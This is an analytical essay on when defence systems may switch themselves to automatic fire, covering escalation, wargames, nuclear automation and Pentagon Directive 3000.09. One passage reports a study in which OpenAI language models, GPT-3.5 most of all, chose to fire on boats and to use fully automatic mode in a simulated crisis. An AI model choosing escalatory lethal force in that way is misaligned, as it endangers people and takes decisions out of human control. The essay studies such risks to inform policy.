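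Requiring independent sensors to agree helps when an opponent creates a false track on one radar, since a heat sensor would find nothing there. It helps less against a physical decoy, which gives both sensors a real object to detect. The Lakshya, an Indian target drone, imitates both the radar and the infrared signature of a fighter, according to DefStrat, so it might fool both sensors. The requirement also lets an opponent prevent the switch to automatic mode during a real attack by disabling either sensor.

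A limit on the number of shots protects the stock of interceptors. If a trigger allows four shots before control returns to the crew, a staged attack can waste only four interceptors. If the opponent then fires real missiles, the crew would be no worse off than without a trigger, apart from the four already used. The limit does little against the opponent's other aims, since a single shot can reveal a battery's position, destroy an airliner or make the defender appear to have fired first.

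Limiting where and when the trigger works does more to protect airliners. If the trigger works only in directions closed to civilian aircraft, an opponent would have to bring an airliner into closed airspace to get it shot down. If the captain also enables the trigger only on certain nights, the opponent cannot be sure it is on, even if the condition that sets it off is public and known to every allied pilot.

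## Can automatic defence start or widen a war?

The earlier comparison counted only the people killed directly by a wrongful engagement. In that example, a trigger on one ship saved 0.3 lives a year and caused one wrongful engagement, killing 150 people, every 1,000 years. If a wrongful engagement also has a chance *w* of starting a war that kills *K* people, the average number of deaths it causes rises to 150 + *wK*. For a war that kills a million people, the trigger causes more deaths than it prevents once *w* is above about one in 6,700.

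The chance that automatic defence will start or widen a war is too small to measure, so the debate is mostly about how it might happen. An invented crisis illustrates the main possibilities. Ships from countries A and B are shadowing each other in a disputed strait, and neither government wants a war. A's destroyer has a defence system that switches itself to automatic mode when it detects a threat, and B's frigate is 40 kilometres away.

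### A mistake that leads to retaliation

1. B's patrol plane, with nine people aboard, descends toward the destroyer to photograph it.
2. The destroyer's software classifies the plane as a missile. The plane crosses the critical range, the system switches itself to automatic fire, and an interceptor destroys the plane.
3. A's government calls the shot an accident. B's government cannot check this, and it knows that A would say the same about a deliberate attack.
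4. B fires missiles at the destroyer so as not to look weak.
5. A has now lost sailors and retaliates in turn.

Self-switching matters only in step 2. People decide each of the later steps, which take hours or days and leave time for an apology, an investigation or a telephone call. Retaliation is not inevitable. The United States accepted that Iraq's attack on the Stark was a mistake, and Iran did not go to war with the United States after the Vincennes shot down its airliner. But Iraq and the United States both opposed Iran at the time, and Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of war. A government with less reason to keep the peace might have retaliated.

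Automation could make A's explanation easier or harder to believe. If B knows that the destroyer can switch itself to automatic fire, an accident is plausible, but A could also use automation as an excuse for a deliberate shot. A trustworthy record would help B judge which had happened. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) propose fitting weapons with digital "glass boxes" that securely record the data passing between a weapon and its controllers. They want these records for enforcing a treaty against autonomous weapons, but A could also use them to show B what the destroyer's crew had and had not ordered.

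### Two systems that react to each other

Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), meaning a conflict that spirals out of control because machines act faster than people can intervene. In the strait, this could happen if B's frigate also had an automatic system, and if its rules allowed it to attack the source of incoming fire:

1. The destroyer's system responds to a false track by launching an interceptor.
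2. The frigate's radar detects a fast object coming from the destroyer. Some naval interceptors can also hit ships, so the frigate's software classifies the launch as an attack.
3. The frigate fires at the object and launches two missiles at the destroyer.
4. The destroyer is now under real attack. If its rules also allow it, it launches missiles at the frigate.

At 300 metres a second, the frigate's missiles would take a little over two minutes to reach the destroyer. In that time the captains might work out what had happened, but the missiles would already be in flight.

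Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, describe a faster version with drone swarms. Two swarms close to each other would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second, and might attack to avoid being destroyed first. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set them off. The two sides could not test this interaction beforehand. Part of the reason, the roboticist Noel Sharkey explains in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, is that each side has to keep its combat software secret so the other cannot learn how to defeat it.

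Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each system responds. Suppose A's system fires *x* shots at B's forces for every shot B fires, and B's system fires *y* shots at A's forces for every shot A fires. Each full round multiplies the number of shots by *xy*. If both systems answer each shot with 1.5 of their own, the number grows about elevenfold in three rounds. If both answer only half the shots, the exchange dies out.

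Both works give a commercial example of runaway growth. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set their prices partly based on each other's, and the price of an out-of-print biology book climbed to $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one seller noticed and intervened.

A system that shoots only at incoming missiles has an *x* of zero, because its interceptors are not aimed at B's forces. If the frigate had also been limited to shooting at incoming weapons, the exchange in the strait would have ended with some wasted interceptors. The flash-war argument is therefore much stronger for systems that can attack ships, launchers or territory. In Sharkey's own scenario, set in 2040, a Russian robot tank shoots down an airliner because of a faulty sensor, and 22 minutes later swarms of tanks are approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and other capitals. This requires weapons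 that can invade a country without an order, and jamming that prevents anyone from recalling them.

### The stock market had a brake

Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, compares a flash war with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to one large automated sale of futures contracts, whose effect fast-trading programs then amplified. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

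This worked because the trades went through exchanges that could refuse or cancel them, and because traders had accepted the exchanges' rules. No equivalent body controls the weapons of ships A and B. Each government can stop only its own weapons, and may lose its ship if it does so while the other keeps firing. Neither government can undo a sinking. The main difference, as Altmann and Sauer point out, is that no authority above the states can enforce shared rules.

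In other ways, the comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a missile takes minutes to cross the strait and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. Small drones fit the comparison better. Two swarms 500 metres apart, closing at 50 metres a second, would meet in ten seconds.

Governments could still partly limit the risk of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which militaries would share information about machine-learning systems they deploy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed similar measures to keep incidents between uncrewed American and Chinese vehicles from escalating. Breaking Defense reported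 that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its drones even if China refused to adopt them or later broke them.

One way a navy can slow escalation on its own is to require a person's order before its ships fire at a launcher. The automatic system would keep shooting down missiles while they waited, so the delay would endanger the ships much less than a pause in all firing.

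### Pressure to strike first

A war could also start without any mistake. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A's defences can stop 30. If B attacks first, 70 get through. If A attacks first and destroys 80 of the missiles before launch, B has only 20 left, and A can stop all of them. A's defences can therefore protect it from retaliation even though they can't stop a full attack. B knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before A does.

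Altmann and Sauer recall that during the Cold War, missile defences and missiles with several warheads raised fears of a first strike, which helped persuade the superpowers to limit both. But the pressure on a state to strike first comes from the number of its missiles that a rival can stop, whether a person or a machine decides when the rival's defences fire. Threat-triggered autonomy adds to the pressure only if it raises that number or if the system can also attack the state's launchers. In the second case, the state might lose its missiles within minutes of any incident, so it would have a stronger reason to use them early.

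Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries that AI could indirectly raise the risk of nuclear war. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a considered decision. They may then adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads arrive) or pre-delegation (letting lower commanders fire under conditions set beforehand). He points out in NTI's *Risky Business* that machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory.

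He also gives reasons to doubt this chain. Leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates, militaries want weapons that work reliably, and nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, since a confident country has little reason to take such risks. He considers the evidence too limited to support even a weak empirical claim.

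The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) used game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, but none of these effects was certain. An earlier RAND study found that a single technology usually contributes to a failure of deterrence without being its main cause. It found the greatest risk where several technologies work together.

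Automatic fire might also prevent a war by making a threat credible. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a scenario imagined by Horowitz, in which American ships in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If the Soviet captains knew this, they would be the ones deciding whether to start a war. The political scientist James Fearon calls this kind of commitment "tying hands", one of two ways to signal resolve that NDU Press (2023) discusses.

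For this to work, Moscow would have to believe the ships were in automatic mode. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, because they may differ only in a software setting. Even if Moscow did believe it, Washington could no longer make exceptions. In the real crisis, President Kennedy let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through the blockade, but a ship following Horowitz's imagined rule would have fired on it.

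### RAND's wargame and later experiments

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study built around a wargame. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

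The players had thought that the machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much. But the fighting later killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game" after the first deaths. The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that the autonomous systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

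The players also used autonomy as a signal by changing their systems' settings to show resolve. If B believes that A puts its ships in automatic mode to show that it is ready to fight, B would see a threat when a self-switching ship changed mode because of a faulty sensor, even though nobody in A's government intended one. B would have to detect the change, perhaps because the ship's fire-control radar came on. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation draws the broader lesson that militaries will have to consider how machines deter people and other machines.

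RAND's game can help identify possible problems, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are. Even if it were a fair sample of future crises, one escalation in one game is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 5 percent. The game also had no comparison group in which the same players faced the same crisis with slower systems. War on the Rocks argues that wargames need controlled variables and many repetitions to produce more than anecdotes. A game's results also depend partly on its designers' assumptions about how machines behave.

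Larger experiments have given less dramatic results. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the rival power used. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. But the games tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, so they don't show what happens when a machine fires.

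*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the situation in the strait. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. In the first round, the teams set rules for a new AI weapon, including whether it could fire fully automatically. The researchers varied what the teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire had killed members of the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

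In the first round, neither the accuracy of the weapon nor the training of its crew significantly affected what the teams did. This gives reason to doubt that commanders would restrict an unreliable system, although the study could have missed a moderate effect because it had only 24 teams on each side of a comparison. China's behaviour did have a significant effect in the second round. The study cannot show whether a misfire leads to war, because all the teams played the Americans, whose weapon had misfired, and the researchers chose China's reaction.

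The researchers also had three OpenAI language models play the game. The oldest, GPT-3.5, was more likely than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fire on Chinese boats and to use the weapon fully automatically. When the researchers added the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 chose these options even more often. All three models are now old, so these tendencies may not apply to current ones. Still, the differences suggest that a routine software update could change how likely a system is to fire.

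According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme and took part in the study, also runs games in which people play both sides of a conflict. Such games could test retaliation directly by having one group decide how to answer a shot that nobody on the other side ordered.

### Can defence prevent escalation?

The best reply to these fears is that most automatic defence destroys uncrewed targets. When an interceptor hits a missile, the attacker loses some money but has no deaths to avenge. The defender suffers no deaths either, so its leaders are freer to do little or nothing in response.

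American policy toward Iranian-backed militias fits this pattern. In the first months of militia attacks on its bases, the United States responded with limited strikes. After the drone attack on Tower 22 killed three soldiers in January 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A working defence at Tower 22 would probably have prevented that larger response.

An estimate of how automatic defence affects the risk of war has to count the wars it might prevent as well as those it might start. In the invented example, the trigger prevents about one hit on the ship every 100 years, or ten for every wrongful engagement. If a hit is at least one-tenth as likely to start a war as a wrongful engagement, the trigger does not raise the overall risk of war.

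Ships have carried automatic guns for more than four decades, and there is no well-documented case of one starting a war. Some of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons treat these guns separately. Altmann and Sauer describe them as fixed systems that repeat programmed actions against objects, within tight limits. Sharkey adds that people switch them on in an emergency, so his exception does not cover a gun that switches itself on.

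The good record is also less reassuring than it looks. Captains who kept Phalanx in manual mode near other aircraft, as the Stark's did, gave the gun few chances to start a war. A gun that switched itself to automatic mode would be ready to fire in those same places. The British and American aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 were on the same side as its crews. An ally is unlikely to retaliate, so those cases provide little evidence of how a rival would react.

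The reply is much weaker if the automatic response includes strikes on launchers. Launchers have crews and may be in cities or on the attacker's own territory, so the attacker would have people to avenge and might see the strike as an invasion. In the model of two reacting systems, *x* would rise above zero. Altmann and Sauer note that some existing systems already aim automatically at the source of incoming fire, which makes it harder to call them purely defensive.

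Crewed aircraft are also a difficult case. A ship may have to shoot down a bomber before it can launch its missiles, because waiting would make the defence harder. But this means killing people who have not yet fired, based on a judgement about their intentions. If that judgement is wrong, the result is the first chain of events in the strait.

### Automated nuclear retaliation

In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated nuclear response that uses AI. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the president too little time to decide. This is the most extreme form of the machine-speed argument. Unlike an interceptor, however, a retaliatory strike cannot save the people an incoming missile is about to kill. Its value lies in convincing the enemy beforehand that an attack would be punished.

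The Soviet Union built something similar, called Perimeter. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it contacted the Soviet General Staff and waited for an answer. If none came, it gave local commanders the authority to launch and fired rockets that carried the launch order. This was a system-invoked shift of authority to other people, not to a machine.

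A retaliation system such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter could in principle make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who know that their own deaths would not prevent retaliation have less reason to fire at the first alarm. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have deterred an enemy.

The false alarm of September 26, 1983 shows the danger of acting on a warning alone. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner, and relations with the United States were very tense, according to *Army of None*. Sharkey writes that Stanislav Petrov's screen showed one missile launch and then four more, and that the word "LAUNCH" then changed to "MISSILE STRIKE", but Petrov reported a malfunction.

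Sharkey says that an autonomous system would have fired in response to the 1983 Soviet false alarm handled by Stanislav Petrov, but that depends on the system's rules. A system that acted on the satellite warning alone would have fired. One that waited for ground radars to confirm the missiles would not have, because there were no missiles to detect. Petrov's job was also to report an attack, not to decide whether to retaliate. The false alarm is therefore strong evidence against relying on one type of sensor, and somewhat weaker evidence against all automatic rules.

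The earlier rule that the odds of a correct alarm must exceed *W*/*M* gives a more general objection. *W*, the loss from firing wrongly, is a nuclear war started by mistake. *M*, the loss from failing to fire at a real attack, is small for a country whose submarines can survive an attack, because its leaders can still retaliate hours or days later. The alarm would therefore have to be almost perfectly reliable. Nobody can confirm this from experience, because early-warning systems have produced several false alarms and have never detected a real nuclear attack. Horowitz points out that, without real examples, developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks.

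A country that fears losing all its nuclear weapons in a first strike has a larger *M* and may be more tempted to automate. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND thought AI could spread this fear by making hidden forces easier to find. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. A mobile launcher can move while the attacker is still relaying its position, and sensors small enough to follow submarines have limited power and communicate poorly underwater.

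The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. The detailed rules behind these political commitments are less clear. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

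AI could also give leaders more time to decide by recognising a launch sooner. But automation earlier in the process can weaken a person's judgement, as it did in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over Korea would probably pass through automated processing, a system that combines data from several sensors, and networked command systems before it reached anyone who could decide. Petrov's distrust of his computer gave him a reason to hesitate. An officer who sees only the combined result and has learned to trust it would find it much harder to recognise a false alarm.

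## Which threats, if any, justify letting a system switch itself?

Nuclear retaliation is the most dangerous thing that anyone has proposed to automate for the sake of speed. A small charge that stops a rocket beside a tank is among the least dangerous. Six tests, which follow from the five premises, help to judge these threats and the ones in between:

1. Time: is the decision window shorter than a person needs, but long enough for the weapon to work?
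2. Earlier activation: would it fail to rely on people to enable automatic fire beforehand?
3. Target: is the incoming object unmanned, and does it move unlike anything else nearby?
4. Surroundings: is the area free of friendly and civilian aircraft and people?
5. Staging: would it cost an opponent a lot to set off the trigger on purpose?
6. Escalation: would a wrong shot be unlikely to widen the conflict?

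A yes to any test counts in favour of self-switching, but the answers should not simply be added up. If people have time to decide, or can reliably enable automatic fire beforehand, even a safe trigger is unnecessary. The other four tests concern the harm a trigger might do, and one very bad answer can outweigh three good ones.

### Seven cases

| Case | Time | Earlier activation | Target | Surroundings | Staging | Escalation | Verdict on self-switching |
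|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile approaching a vehicle | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Acceptable as a backup |
| Sea-skimming missile in open ocean | Yes, if supersonic | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Justified within narrow limits |
| Rockets aimed at a base | Often | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Drone raid over a city | Rarely | No | Partly | No | No | Mostly | Not justified |
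| Fast aircraft near civil air routes | Rarely | Sometimes | No | No | No | No | Not justified |
| Space-based interception of a long-range missile | Depends on the design | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Not justified as a standing permission |
| Strikes on launchers, or nuclear retaliation | No | Rarely | No | No | No | No | Not justified |

#### A projectile approaching a vehicle

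A rocket-propelled grenade arrives too quickly for anyone to approve a shot at it. It is easy to recognise, because little else flies straight at a vehicle at 300 metres a second. The countermeasure works only a short distance from the vehicle, so a mistake is very unlikely to start a war. An opponent could fire cheap dummy rockets to use up the countermeasures, but this tactic would work against any automatic setting.

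A vehicle's crew can normally switch the system on before driving into danger. A trigger would help mainly if they had turned it off while soldiers walked alongside and then forgotten to turn it back on. Self-switching is acceptable as a backup in that case. Its weakest assumption is that the soldiers have moved away. If they are still near the vehicle, the fragments that destroy a rocket could also kill them.

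#### A sea-skimming missile in open ocean

Defending ships against missiles is the strongest case for letting a system switch itself. A supersonic missile gives the crew about 13 seconds to respond, and the Stark and the Hanit both had capable defences that were not in automatic mode when missiles arrived. Far from land, few harmless objects fly that fast a few metres above the water, and airliners cross the ocean at an altitude of about ten kilometres. To fake an attack, an opponent would need a fast, low-flying target drone, which costs much more than a foam decoy, or a way to create a false track electronically.

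A narrow permission to let the system switch itself is therefore justified for a ship with no friendly jets nearby. The weakest assumption is that no friendly jets will arrive. Near an aircraft carrier, jets regularly return low over the sea, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for missiles. The case for the permission is also weaker when the threat is a subsonic missile, because a ready crew could often decide within 70 seconds. A captain who expects an attack should still order automatic mode rather than wait for the trigger.

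#### Rockets aimed at a base

Suppose a rocket fired from eight kilometres away takes 25 seconds to arrive. Tracking takes five seconds, the gun's bullets need two seconds to reach the rocket, and they must hit it at least three seconds before impact. That leaves 15 seconds, enough for one person to approve a shot at one rocket but not shots at six.

Unpowered rockets are easier to recognize than most other threats because they follow an arc that an aircraft would not fly, and software can calculate where they will land. But a base stays in one place and has people on duty day and night, so its commander can leave automatic mode on. Self-switching adds little unless the base often turns its guns off, for example while helicopters land. The weakest assumption in this argument is that someone always remembers to turn them back on. If that is false, a trigger that responds only to rocket arcs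 would be a reasonable backup.

#### A drone raid over a city

A Shahed-136 takes about 16 minutes to fly the last 50 kilometres to a city. In that time, people can approve targets in groups or order automatic fire in a threatened district. A trigger would also work badly here because some drones resemble light aircraft, the defenders' own aircraft and interceptor drones share the sky, and a cheap foam decoy could set it off. Even a correct shot can drop wreckage on the people below, so a person should consider where the drone will fall.

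Delay also carries risk. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo speeds up approval of the equipment but does not change the rules for using it. The distinction is sensible because taking months to buy a gun is a different problem from taking seconds to fire it.

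Letting a system switch itself to autonomous fire is not justified over a city. This conclusion depends most on drones arriving slowly enough for crews to handle. If 50 drones reached one district in the same minute, people might have to leave the shooting to machines, but they would normally see the raid coming and could order the switch themselves.

#### Fast aircraft near civil air routes

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. The captain of the Vincennes had less time than that, but a simple trigger would probably also have led to the airliner being shot down. Captains sometimes keep automatic mode off near air routes to protect airliners, so relying on them to turn it on in advance can fail. But a trigger that turned it on there would endanger the airliners again.

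Self-switching is not justified against the aircraft, partly because it has people aboard and any pilot can try to provoke the system by flying toward it. If the aircraft launches a missile, the system can respond to the missile, which is a much clearer target. The weakest assumption here is that the ship could stop that missile. If it could not, holding fire on the aircraft might get the ship's crew killed, and the captain would have to decide whether to take that risk.

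#### Space-based interception of a long-range missile

The time people have to decide about a missile in its boost phase depends largely on how many interceptors are in orbit. Satellites can easily detect the heat of a large rocket but cannot determine its purpose. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into space every year, some with astronauts aboard, and no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at another. In peacetime, nearly every alarm would be false unless the system could reliably exclude space launches and missile tests.

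A standing permission is not justified, because a wrong shot might destroy a Russian or Chinese rocket over that country's own territory. During a war with North Korea, leaders could order automatic interception of every missile launched from there, which would be an operator-invoked shift. This assumes that a crisis would come before the first missile. If none did, the missile would pass the orbiting interceptors before leaders gave the order.

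#### Strikes on launchers, or nuclear retaliation

An interceptor has to fire before a missile arrives, but a strike on the launcher can't stop a missile already in flight and can only prevent the next launch. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, but that is usually enough time for a person to decide. The launcher has a crew and may be in a city, and an opponent could provoke the strike by staging a single shot.

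Nuclear retaliation can wait even longer if some of the country's weapons would survive an attack. That is the argument's weakest assumption, but a government that doubts it would do better to hide or protect its weapons, because an automatic launch on a false alarm would start the war it fears. Neither kind of strike justifies letting a system switch itself.

### Why so few cases qualify

Passing the test for the target makes it harder to pass the test for earlier activation. Captains mostly keep automatic mode off because they don't trust the weapon to ignore friendly aircraft. If a trigger could reliably tell a missile from a jet, designers could give the weapon the same rule for choosing targets, and the captain could leave automatic mode on all day. A trigger that could not tell them apart would be dangerous for the same reason the weapon is.

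Self-switching therefore has a distinct use in only two situations. In one, the trigger has evidence that the weapon lacks. For example, an old gun may judge targets only by their movement, while a separate receiver on the ship detects the radar signal of a homing missile.

In some cases, automatic mode has drawbacks besides shooting at the wrong thing. A ship may keep its radar off so that the enemy can't detect its transmissions, which means it can't leave a radar-guided gun on. Once a missile is on its way, hiding matters much less, and a passive receiver could switch on both the radar and the gun. Similarly, if a vehicle's crew turned off its protection system for the sake of nearby soldiers who have since left, an incoming threat could switch it back on.

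### Conditions for a narrow permission

A defensible permission would need limits on what the system can do after it switches. Suppose a frigate is sailing alone and its captain enables a trigger on these terms:

1. Interceptors only: the system may fire at incoming missiles, but never at ships, crewed aircraft or launch sites.
2. A bounded area: the target must be within nine kilometres, below 50 metres, and inside a 120-degree arc to the north.
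3. A short duration: the permission runs from 18:00 to midnight and ends unless the captain renews it.
4. A shot limit: after four shots, control returns to the crew.
5. An immediate alert: an alarm identifies the track and the weapon as soon as the system switches.
6. A working stop control: one action stops all further fire, and the crew can also block the trigger in advance.
7. Realistic testing: testers have tried to fool the trigger with returning jets, faulty identification equipment and staged approaches.

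The limits on direction and time can greatly reduce the danger to others. The arc covers a third of all directions, and six hours is a quarter of the day. If harmless traffic is spread evenly, only one-twelfth of it can set off the trigger. In the earlier invented example, self-switching saved 0.3 lives a year and took 0.15. If the captain's limits cover 80 percent of attacks, it saves 0.24 lives a year and takes 0.0125. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost rises from 2 to about 19. An opponent who learned the limits could attack from the south or after midnight, but the ship would then be no worse off than without a trigger.

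The shot limit is needed because people may be slow to use the stop control. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered a ceasefire. A system that fired every 30 seconds could fire ten times in that time. With a limit of four, it would stop after four shots even if nobody reacted. Neither control reliably prevents the first wrongful shot.

Blocking the trigger in advance also carries a risk. On the Hanit, a trigger that could not override the officer's decision to turn off Barak would not have protected the ship.

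The testing condition is the hardest for outsiders to verify. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, already requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, in case new conditions require further tests.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives reason to doubt that the Pentagon always follows its guidance on AI. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Officials on four said their projects' requirements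 did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised positions. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Still, a navy that wants to field a self-switching gun should have to publish more than an assurance that it has tested the gun.

### People who would allow more, and people who would allow none

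Emil Michael wanted a general permission because he thought no list of exceptions could be complete. That objection is weaker against tests like these, because officials could apply them to a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Michael is also right that holding fire can kill people. The definition of failure in Directive 3000.09 reflects this by stating that reducing risk to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets".

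The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine could allow much more autonomy than the verdicts here, since it considers completely autonomous systems for targeting in general. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance would also give AI a role in counterstrikes. Neither position is illegal merely because it removes people from the decision. US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But the short flight of an incoming missile is not a reason to automate the choice of targets to attack.

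The view at the other extreme, that only people may authorise force, can be read in two ways. If a person must approve every shot, vehicles could not use active protection systems, because the rocket would arrive before anyone could approve the shot. If a person may authorise a limited set of shots in advance, vehicles could use these systems, and a captain could order automatic mode for the night. On this second reading, a system may switch itself only if a person who knew the local situation had enabled the trigger. An official's approval of the trigger for a whole fleet months earlier would not be enough.

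The case for keeping a person involved is stronger in some settings than in others. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires, and asks who would be accountable. Those assessments include telling civilians from combatants and judging whether an attack would harm civilians disproportionately. Doubt about machines' ability to make them is a powerful reason to keep a person involved over a city. There is little to assess over an empty ocean if the object really is a missile, and the objection becomes that the system might have misidentified it. Accountability is a problem in both settings, although a record of who enabled the trigger, and on what terms, would help.

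The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, A News reported in November 2026. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants a ban on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on others.

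The frigate's seven terms are close to the ICRC's limits, and interceptors that destroy rockets and missiles could probably meet those limits too. Predictability would be the greatest difficulty. The operator of any autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit or when, and the crew of a self-switching weapon also may not know when it will become able to fire. Limiting permission to one night and one direction reduces that uncertainty, while a trigger that is always on worldwide leaves it almost unlimited.

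### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post during the dispute with Anthropic, is one of the three who must approve it before development. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

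Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. The main exemption is for weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- The weapon selects and engages "materiel targets", which broadly means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
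- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or other platform with people aboard.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that meets the directive's standard of human judgement. The exemption clearly fits the defence of vehicles, ships and bases. It fits defence against the drone raid less clearly, because a city is not obviously an installation. Interceptors in orbit are hard to describe as local defence, and a strike on a launcher does not intercept anything, so both would probably need senior review. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to the Pentagon's dictionary, so the directive's own text does not settle whether a fighter with a pilot aboard counts.

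The exemption does not address who makes the switch. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention, and the text supports two readings of "activated". If activation means the start of automatic fire, a person arguably has to order it, because the directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions. If activation means turning on the whole system, a gun searching in manual mode is already active, and its later move to automatic fire might need no human order.

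Other parts of the directive would constrain a self-switching weapon. Engagements must stay within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A gun that switched itself on after its crew had deliberately chosen manual mode would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The directive also covers testing of a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move between operating states. Adding a trigger to a weapon already in service changes this table, and the Pentagon's testing office may require new operational tests of the whole system. No clause specifies whether a person or the system may start such a transition.

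One added sentence could close the gap, for example by requiring a named commander to enable any system-invoked shift for a stated place and period. The Pentagon has had an opportunity to add it, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to June 5, which puts the deadline at about September 3. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. That definition is compatible with a rule about named commanders but does not require one.

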